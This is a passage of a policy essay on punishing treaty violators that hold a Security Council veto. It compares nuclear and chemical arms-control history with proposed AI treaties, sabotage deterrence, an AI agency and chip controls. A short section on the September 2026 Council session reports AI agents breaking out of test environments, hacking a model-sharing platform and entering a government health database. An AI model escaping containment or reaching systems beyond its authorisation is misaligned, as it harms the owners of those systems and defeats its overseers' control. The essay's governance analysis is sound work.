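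Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022, and in January 2023 the United States formally found it in breach. The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Washington had once withheld a new treaty to make Moscow comply with an old one, but Putin was withholding inspections over a war that New START did not cover.

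The United States called the suspension legally invalid and, according to the State Department, responded in kind with four countermeasures. It withheld its twice-yearly data on its nuclear forces, its notifications about them, and technical data from missile tests. It also stopped helping Russian inspectors and revoked their visas. It offered to reverse all four measures if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia never did.

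These measures withheld about as much information from Russia as Russia was withholding from the United States. But Russia had already decided it could manage without the inspections, so losing the American data was unlikely to change its mind.

Reciprocity probably did more to preserve the limits on warheads. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, and both had spare warheads they could load onto existing missiles, so neither could expect to stay ahead for long by breaking the limits. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because neither side could inspect the other after 2022, and the cost of loading more warheads may have been enough to deter both.

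New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep observing its limits if the United States did the same, but on the day it expired Donald Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a better treaty instead. Six days later, Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as Washington did. The Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026) quoted the State Department's arms control chief, Christopher Yeaw, as saying of any informal deal, "I know of no such agreement."

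### A lost seat in The Hague

The OPCW can penalise a great power without the Security Council's approval. Its forty-one-member Executive Council supervises its work, and no state can veto who sits on it. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council for the first time, when the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania over Russia to the Eastern European seats.

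Western governments had by then accused Russia of using a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported that the State Department had repeatedly found Russia in breach of the convention. Russia denied the accusations. The OPCW's laboratories had confirmed which poisons were used, but the organisation had not formally ruled that Russia was responsible.

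The election was therefore a political rebuke. States did not have to give reasons for their votes, and some may have been protesting the invasion of Ukraine. Russia stayed in the convention and kept its vote in the full conference of members. Its behavior did not obviously improve afterwards. In May 2024 the United States accused it of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and Russia denied this too.

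OPCW members could go further and suspend Russia's rights, as they did Syria's in 2021. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, urged them to do so if Russia refused to admit inspectors. But suspension would remove only privileges inside the OPCW, and a government willing to use chemical weapons in a war probably doesn't value those privileges enough to stop.

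### What would a waiver have changed?

Acheson was right that no sanction would be automatic. Governments decided for themselves whether to respond, and those that did chose measures whose consequences they could accept. The ABM, INF and New START treaties gave the Security Council no part in punishing violations. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, preferred to argue in private commissions and to keep the right to withdraw. Waiving the veto would have made little difference to those treaties, because nobody was relying on the Council to enforce them.

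But Acheson was wrong to equate enforcement with war. The United States got the radar demolished without fighting, by refusing to conclude a treaty. This worked without a Council decision or a large alliance, though it required a violator that wanted something only the United States could give.

Baruch's supporters can point to the arms control treaties that have since collapsed. Russian violations damaged the American case for arms control, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress cite them when arguing that the United States should prepare for a future without limits on Russian weapons. The INF Treaty has ended, and New START expired with nothing to replace it. The treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe broke down in 2023, when Russia withdrew and the United States suspended its obligations. A government that sees its rival break one agreement with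 little penalty has good reason to question the value of another.

Yet a treaty can survive when a violator goes unpunished. The Biological Weapons Convention survived the largest violation of all, and its membership grew from 140 states at the start of 1997 to 186 at the end of 2024. The INF Treaty ended because the United States withdrew in response to a violation. The war in Ukraine did much of the damage to New START, and a better system for punishing nuclear violations would not have prevented that.

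The waiver would have been most useful after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and only in the limited form that the 1972 negotiators rejected, which would have removed the veto over investigations. If the United States had then won nine votes, the Council could have sent experts to the city in 1980. The Soviet Union would have had to admit them or openly break its promise to cooperate, almost ten years before Pasechnik defected. Soviet officials would still have had months to hide the evidence. Even a successful investigation would have punished nobody, but it would have given other governments better grounds for delaying START until the Soviet Union dealt with the laboratories as well as the radar.

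## What do proposed AI agreements say about punishing a violator that holds a veto?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. If the United States and China signed one, they would be the countries best able to cheat on it, because they lead the field. As permanent members of the Security Council, each could also veto UN sanctions against itself. In 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed several ways of dealing with a violator. Some depend on a vote, and others on one state's willingness to act against another.

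### The Council session of September 2026

France, which held the Council's presidency, called a meeting on AI for 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Shortly before the meeting, a UN scientific panel had described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

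Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build some of the most powerful models, asked the Council for controls. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted common ways to measure what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for checking what frontier models can do. Neither list, as Xinhua reported it, included a penalty for a government that broke the rules.

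Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, was harder on the companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told delegates that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and release. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants.

The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He had already said at a Council meeting a year earlier that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

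*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and attacked "digital hegemony". He also said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. Russia's deputy representative argued that states should set their own controls and that any dialogue had to be between governments and based on consensus, according to a Chinese-language report for Xinhua by Shang and Tan (2026). Britain and France favoured common rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put the subject at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

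China and the United States take opposite positions on the principle of international governance, but they differ less on punishment. Although Fu asked for shared governance, nothing in his reported remarks suggests that China would let other states judge a Chinese laboratory. Russia's demand for consensus would give every participant a veto. At least two of the five permanent members, and probably three, therefore want to keep final authority over their own AI.

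### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the day after the Council session. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi in its headline as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. But they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Huizhong Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

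The American and Chinese governments used different words for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" instead. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty with penalties would need both governments to accept one definition of the offence.

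Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on what BigGo Finance called "minimum guardrails" (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, gave the most specific account the next day. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. That leaves open what makes an action major, who would check, and what would follow a breach. Checking would be very hard, since an outsider can't tell from a missile's flight whether an officer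 approved it.

All five permanent members support one new body. In October, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research started a forum on military AI within a centre that the five help fund, as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported. It is also drafting voluntary guidelines for industry.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. So far they have agreed to talk and to warn each other. Penalties appear only in proposals that no government has adopted.

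### A council of two

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The institute's researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built with present methods.

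The draft sets limits on quantities that inspectors can count. It forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as many. Runs above 10²² operations need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s must be kept at a monitored site. The H100 was a leading Nvidia chip at the time, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

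A state that exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever purpose it claims. Lilienthal's Board took the same approach to uranium mines.

The draft differs from Baruch's plan on voting. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the coalition. The Council can act only by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and monitors their use.

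Suppose Chinese intelligence officers believe that the United States is hiding a forbidden training run on a military base. Beijing notifies Washington, which has thirty-six hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is poor, Beijing can ask for a challenge inspection. The Executive Council would need American consent to order one, and inspectors would then have to get in within twenty-four hours of the order. Washington would also have to approve the inspectors.

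Beijing could next ask for a ruling that the United States had broken the agreement. After such a ruling, the Executive Council may demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures. Under the consensus rule, the United States could presumably block the ruling as well. The UN Charter has a narrow clause that keeps an accused member out of some decisions, but the draft has no such clause.

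This gives an accused great power more protection than the Soviet Union was asking for by the end of 1946, when Molotov said that no state could use a veto to keep inspectors out. The practical difference is smaller than that comparison suggests, because inspectors would already be working at declared data centres without a fresh vote for each visit, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. Each government would also use its own spies to verify compliance. A veto would block the official finding and keep inspectors out of an undeclared site, but the accuser might still know a good deal.

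Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that no agreement is viable without both countries and that a small council can act fast. Their case is strengthened by the fact that a waiver like Baruch's would produce no neutral majority on a two-member council. If the accused had to abstain, the accuser would decide the case alone. A waiver would start to make sense if the Executive Council grew, but under the present rule each new member would also have a veto.

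The draft also requires each state to set penalties that deter its own researchers from forbidden work. A footnote suggests that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence. Baruch had similarly invoked Nuremberg. Punishing individuals could work against a rogue company, but a government running the project itself is unlikely to arrest its own staff.

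### Protective actions

The real enforcement is in Article XII, which requires no vote. Any member of the coalition may take "Protective Actions" against a state or anyone else, signatory or not, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to.

Except in an emergency, the acting state must first try milder steps, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. It must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members, including the one under attack, promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms.

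Neither Washington nor Beijing could block such an action by voting. The Executive Council reviews it only afterwards, and can impose consequences if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. But an acting state that sits on the Council could presumably veto a finding against itself, just as a violator could. For example, if American aircraft bombed a Chinese data centre on bad intelligence, the United States could block a ruling in China's favour.

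Under Article XII, the state that acts also decides whether its evidence is credible. The "yellow rain" accusation suggests that bad intelligence is a serious possibility.

The promise not to retaliate has the same weakness as Baruch's waiver, because a government would have to keep it just after breaking a more important promise.

Like Baruch's delegation, the draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. It adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the speed of the threat. But a training run is even harder to describe as an armed attack than the early steps towards a bomb that Baruch's delegation had in mind, and two governments could not override the Charter by agreeing to treat it as one.

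The strongest objection to the article is that it would have nuclear powers bomb each other. Its drafters accept that protective actions can escalate, but reply that strikes are a last resort and narrowly aimed. They also argue that the threat must be explicit to deter a government that wrongly thinks superintelligence would benefit it. They expect leaders to be willing to use limited force once they understand the danger.

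That reply is stronger than it first looks. In the earlier model of enforcement, a great power that thinks its survival is at stake will fight regardless of what the Council decides, and anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should think survival is at stake. But the reply only works if the enforcing government believes this firmly enough to risk a nuclear war. The violator presumably thinks its own project is safe, and would see the attack as unprovoked. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. They don't settle the matter, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons or a veto.

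Others may object that the warning would come too late. The draft lets countries keep their chips under supervision, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run on machines it already had. Scher and colleagues concede that dismantling the chips and the factories might extend the warning time to a decade or more. They chose not to do so in order to preserve the useful work that existing AI does, and say they are "optimistic" that good verification and political will would be enough.

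A member can leave on twelve months' notice, after removing its large chip clusters or making them permanently unusable. The other members may still act against it if it then tries to build superintelligence. According to the draft's commentary, which cites North Korea, such terms are hard to enforce in practice against a departing state.

### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, bases punishment on sabotage by rival states rather than on a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival lasting dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the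 Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

The violation here is a bid for dominance, and the rival's intelligence services decide whether one is under way. The penalty escalates from spying and covert interference in a training run to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. There is no tribunal or vote. The United States and China could each veto a Security Council resolution on the matter, but a veto would not undo the damage. To block the penalty, a government would have to defend its computers or threaten something worse in return.

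Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make these threats more predictable. They recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also recommend that governments accept some inspection so that rivals don't mistake ordinary AI services for a bid for supremacy. In 1946, Bernard Brodie similarly put more faith in the fear of retaliation than in any international agency.

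Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued in 2025 that sabotage would deter much less reliably than nuclear weapons do. A rival might not detect the dangerous project in time, might not know how much progress to tolerate before attacking, and could not be sure that an attack would set the work back for long. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such critics in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think a project big enough to matter is hard to hide from a determined intelligence service, and that threats can deter without an exact red line.

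The argument that violations can be detected is fair, at least while the work needs enormous data centres and large staffs. The doubt about how much an attack would achieve is harder to answer, because engineers can copy a trained model to another building in advance, whereas a bombed reactor takes years to rebuild. Both schemes rest on the threat of attack, but the draft treaty has the clear advantage of setting a limit of 10²⁴ operations, so each side knows in advance what will provoke an attack.

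### An atomic agency for AI

The older idea is to create a counterpart of the IAEA for AI. Academics, companies and the UN Secretary-General took it up in 2023, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how such an agency might deal with offenders. Devices built into AI chips would certify that the owner was following the rules, and auditors would step in when someone contested the result. For serious or repeated violations, the agency would refer the case to a "multilateral enforcement body", much as the IAEA's board refers cases to the Security Council. Participating states could then restrict exports to the offender and cut it off from shared computing centres.

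Whether a violator can be punished then depends on how the enforcement body votes. If it is the Security Council, the United States and China can each veto a binding penalty. If it is a new body that decides by majority, both would have to accept being outvoted, and judging by Kratsios's speeches, the United States would almost certainly refuse. Even if the Council ordered force, it has no troops of its own to send. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) mentions the Military Staff Committee, which was meant to help direct such troops. The committee reported in 1948 that it could not complete its task, and it still meets, with no formal agenda items.

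*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines the IAEA as a model for AI governance, finds that the agency "lacks enforcement teeth independent of the Security Council", where a permanent member can protect its partners. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) raises the harder case of a state that can use its veto to shield itself, and concludes that AI governance needs some mechanism to prevent this. Instead of referral to a higher authority, it proposes making research grants conditional on compliance. That might restrain a university laboratory, but it would not restrain a defence ministry, which does not apply for grants.

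By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a system for pausing AI development, presents the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA together as a regime whose rules states have agreed, verified and enforced. This is broadly right about agreement and verification, but the North Korean and Iranian cases favour the sceptics on enforcement.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also lists enforcement among the common criticisms of the idea, along with the speed of AI development, the importance of private companies, and the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points to the IAEA's growth in answer to the charge that the agency has failed. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but its inspections are now extensive and intrusive, and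 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. The paper also disputes the claim that there is no consensus, finding remarkable agreement among the leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security.

This is a good answer about inspection, and it shows that a weak agency can grow stronger, but it does not deal with the veto, which is as strong now as it was in 1957. Governments that agree AI is dangerous can still disagree about who may punish whom. *Silicon Sovereigns* says there is "no appetite" for anything nearly so elaborate. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency, although the Secretary-General had backed one the year before.

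The penalties are also a weak point. Cutting off chips would hurt most countries badly, but the United States already restricts what China can buy, even with no treaty in place. It tightened the rules again just before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the best chips they could still buy while their country built its own supply. He thought China was many years behind, but the United States has already used up part of this threat, and a coalition could hardly use it against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips.

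Bengio's licensing scheme would apply to developers. A company would need approval before training a frontier model and would have to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers their own reasons to look for problems. He did not say who would issue or revoke licences. Presumably national regulators would, in which case the penalty would resemble the licence cancellations that Evatt proposed in 1946.

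Since private companies build most frontier AI, licensing could stop many violations before they became disputes between states. But a government can approve its own companies' projects without scrutiny, or run the project itself, and Washington would not need a veto to do either. Bengio acknowledged in his speech that trust within the Council is fragile, but argued that all nations have a reason to cooperate because "the race threatens every nation". That gives governments a reason to sign, but a weaker reason to keep complying once they suspect that a rival has stopped.

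### Who could block a penalty?

| Proposal | Who finds a violation | Who votes | Penalty | Who carries it out | Could Washington or Beijing block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement: Executive Council | Technical body, inspectors, national intelligence | The United States and China, by consensus | More monitoring, loss of chips, a call for sanctions | Member states | Yes, either of them |
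| Draft superintelligence agreement: protective actions | The state that acts | Nobody beforehand | Sanctions, sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | Any member state | Not by voting |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rival intelligence services | Nobody | Sabotage, then strikes | Rival states | Not by voting |
| Agency on the atomic model | Devices in chips, auditors | An enforcement body | Export controls, loss of shared computing | Participating states | Yes, if that body is the Security Council or needs consensus |
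| Licensing of developers | Independent experts | Presumably national regulators | Presumably loss of the licence | National governments | Yes, by not enforcing it at home |

Scher and colleagues mention a further penalty that they left out of their draft: disabling a country's chips. American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in their large chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. Or manufacturers could build in locks that need regular approval from several countries, so that a state's chips would stop working if it left the agreement.

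Like snapback, this would not require a vote that the accused could block, and unlike snapback, it could work against a permanent member. It would also be far less dangerous than an air raid. But each government would be giving its rival the power to switch off computers that much of its economy might depend on, and the rival could use that power in a trade dispute or by mistake.

The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues suggest that such methods need only "a little technological investment", but they also warn that current systems for monitoring chips remotely probably have flaws that would let an owner get round them. A switch can also turn off only the chips that contain one, and a government that had hidden a data centre from the inspectors would still have that data centre.

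## Does the 1946 case for punishment without a veto hold for AI?

In 1946, the United States gave two main reasons for waiving the veto: a government making a bomb would move faster than the Council could debate, and a guilty great power would vote to acquit itself. Both reasons seem stronger for AI, because a government with enough chips could train a powerful model in weeks, and the two countries best able to do so hold vetoes. But if a violator moves that fast, a penalty has little time to hurt it, even without a veto.

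### Was the veto worth fighting over?

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the atomic talks for lessons that might apply to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the veto was "strategically irrelevant" and that Baruch's delegation misjudged its importance. Like Acheson, Lippmann and Wallace, they reason that the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which needs no vote. They add that Baruch may have left himself little room to compromise on the veto because he had oversold its importance to Americans. A president who told voters that no AI treaty was worth having without a veto waiver would be in the same position.

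They are right about war, but their conclusion is too broad when applied to trade, because a binding Council order might get reluctant countries to join an embargo.

War may be the only real sanction, but the United States did not use it when it had the best chance, from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals, columnists and intellectuals who wanted to stop the Soviet programme by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on its atomic plants. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. But the public was tired of war, and most of the army had gone home. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners had great trouble choosing targets. Many officials also thought a Soviet bomb was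 years away.

Some of these obstacles would be smaller today, since a large data centre is much easier to find than a secret reactor was in 1948. But the target would have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union then lacked. Truman's government did not attack the Soviet programme even then, so a government today seems unlikely to attack a rival that could destroy its cities unless it is far more frightened than Truman's was.

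*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of the same danger. It argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, and questions whether a treaty needs very strong enforcement. It cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of halting AI development, who wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The paper suggests that once political leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

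That may be true while both governments share the fear, but enforcement matters most when one of them stops believing in the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory than those of the bomb, which the world had seen destroy two cities. Researchers who favour a halt also haven't settled what should follow a breach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open questions how governments should respond to violations and what the steps of escalation should be.

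### How much warning would there be?

Baruch estimated that a government which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months. The nearest equivalent for AI is a government that expels inspectors from a data centre and starts a forbidden training run. The length of the run, *T*, depends on the number of arithmetic operations it needs, *N*, the number of chips, *c*, and the useful operations each chip performs per second, *r*:

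*T* = *N* / (*c* × *r*).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train, according to New York Times figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's peak, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, on 100,000 chips and about 29 days on a million.

The leading companies already have more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI devoted about half of its computing power to research and training that year and the rest to serving customers, but a government in a hurry could redirect the customers' share to training as well.

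| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 870,000 (half of OpenAI's) | 3 days | 33 days | 330 days |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1.74 million (all of OpenAI's) | 2 days | 17 days | 166 days |

The last row is a lower limit for one company, because no developer could immediately switch every chip to a single run and keep them all working at that rate. But a government could use chips from more than one company. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a state could also commandeer chips that serve other businesses. It would then have to spread the run over several sites, which Epoch AI considers one way for developers to keep expanding their runs.

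The table also depends on how much computing a dangerous system would need, which nobody knows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the system a treaty most needs to prevent takes 10²⁸ operations, a million chips would need about 290 days, not far short of Baruch's year. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that takes 29 days now would take about three days two years from now, with the same daily spending.

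All this assumes that the violator has to train a model from scratch. If a government takes over a model that one of its companies has already trained, other countries get no warning, because there is no training run to detect and officials can copy the files to another building before anyone abroad knows. Baruch could argue that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, but a government with one model can run as many copies as it has chips for.

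Twenty-nine days is enough time for the Council to vote, since in 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after a nuclear test. But somebody would first have to confirm the alarm, perhaps by sending inspectors or checking the computers' logs, and an embargo works slowly. In the invented figures used earlier for deterrence, the violator would lose 5 units from a one-month embargo but would gain 30 from the violation. The speed of AI therefore weakens the case for waiving the veto and strengthens the case for controls that apply before a run begins.

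The warning could start earlier, while the violator was still building. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as roughly 1.5 million American homes, and a site near that scale is hard to hide. If a treaty banned such sites, other governments would have the whole construction period to respond. But if it allowed them for ordinary business, an outsider could see the building and its power lines without knowing whether the chips inside were being used to serve customers or train a new model.

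Penalties can also continue after a training run ends. Once a country had finished a bomb, it would have been dangerous to keep punishing it, but no AI model that exists today protects a country from an embargo. A treaty on ordinary frontier models could therefore rely on penalties that take years to hurt, and waiving the veto might help bring more countries into enforcing them. If superintelligence gave its owner the power its critics fear, penalties would have to work before it was completed.

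### Two governments with something to lose

In 1946 the United States had the bomb and a friendly majority in the Council, so it gave up little by offering to waive its veto. The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources early, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Washington could then have pulled out once it had learned what it wanted, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace complained at the time that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

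The United States and China are more evenly placed. Both lead in AI and both have a veto, so each would be giving up its power to block its own punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the conditions that might have made atomic control possible, since equals can more easily find a symmetrical bargain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

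Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A treaty that froze both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead, and Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival will not think such a deal fair.

But China would have enough computing power to cheat. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents. If China had a tenth of that, it had between 1.2 and 1.7 million. A tenth of those chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in six to eight months, and half of them could do it in five to seven weeks. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates for different dates and assumes that Chinese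 sites use their chips as efficiently as American ones. Still, it suggests that both countries could break a treaty, although they would not benefit equally from keeping it.

The order of the stages could cause trouble again. Outsiders can estimate the computing power of American companies from their financial filings and their statements about electricity. They know less about what Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military have. Washington would therefore gain more than Beijing from an agreement that began by counting everyone's chips, just as it would have gained more than Moscow from the uranium survey, unless the United States gave up something of similar value at the same stage.

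Neither government could count on winning a vote, either. Russia and China needed their vetoes to end the Iran panel in September 2026. In June and September 2025, the United States cast the only vote against resolutions on Gaza that the fourteen other members supported. Because both sides would take a real risk, a waiver would be fairer now than in 1946, but it would also be harder to get either to sign.

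### Withholding chips

The most important penalty already in use did not need a Security Council vote. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, as Ho and colleagues note. Governments can agree on which exports to control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. Wasil and colleagues record accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. Governments that act under their own export laws avoid this veto as well as the Council's.

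A chip embargo takes years to have its full effect. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If total stocks grow at the same rate, a country that gets no new chips will have 40 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16 per cent after two. This is a severe penalty for a country that wants to stay at the frontier, but it would not stop a training run that will finish next month, because installed chips keep working.

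The penalty also weakens as the target builds its own chip factories. If the country in this example made half of the chips it could no longer import, it would have 70 per cent of its expected computing power after a year instead of 40. An embargo gives the country a strong reason to build those factories.

Chip controls against the United States are harder to imagine. American companies design the leading chips, but most are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off an American violator, but both depend heavily on American technology and military support and would probably be the last to join such an embargo. China could instead withhold rare-earth metals, which many industries need and most of which are refined in China. When it restricted their export in 2025, it showed that it could hurt American manufacturers without the Council's help.

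Suppliers could make the threat more predictable by agreeing on it in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential supplies from countries that stayed out. They could extend this to violators by shipping chips quarterly, and only after a clean inspection report. Deliveries would then stop by default, without a decision that a violator could veto.

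Critics object that a club of chip suppliers would deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, as they say the nuclear rules have. The chips also have far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, so cutting them off would hurt hospitals and banks as well as the laboratory that broke the rules. A chip embargo is therefore a heavier penalty than an atomic embargo, and governments will hesitate to use it.

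Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay on what the Baruch Plan might teach about AI, suggests that "partial, targeted enforcement" may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. Chip controls are an example of such enforcement. Their record so far supports a modest version of the claim, since they have limited what China can buy but have not kept it from becoming one of the two leaders in AI.

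### Firms, officials and engineers

Baruch wanted to punish individuals on the Nuremberg principle, and on this point the Soviet plan was closer to his than the dispute over the veto suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it also treated violations as a crime against humanity, but it left the penalties to each country's own laws. Both sides accepted that individuals could be guilty, but they disagreed about whose courts would try a Soviet minister.

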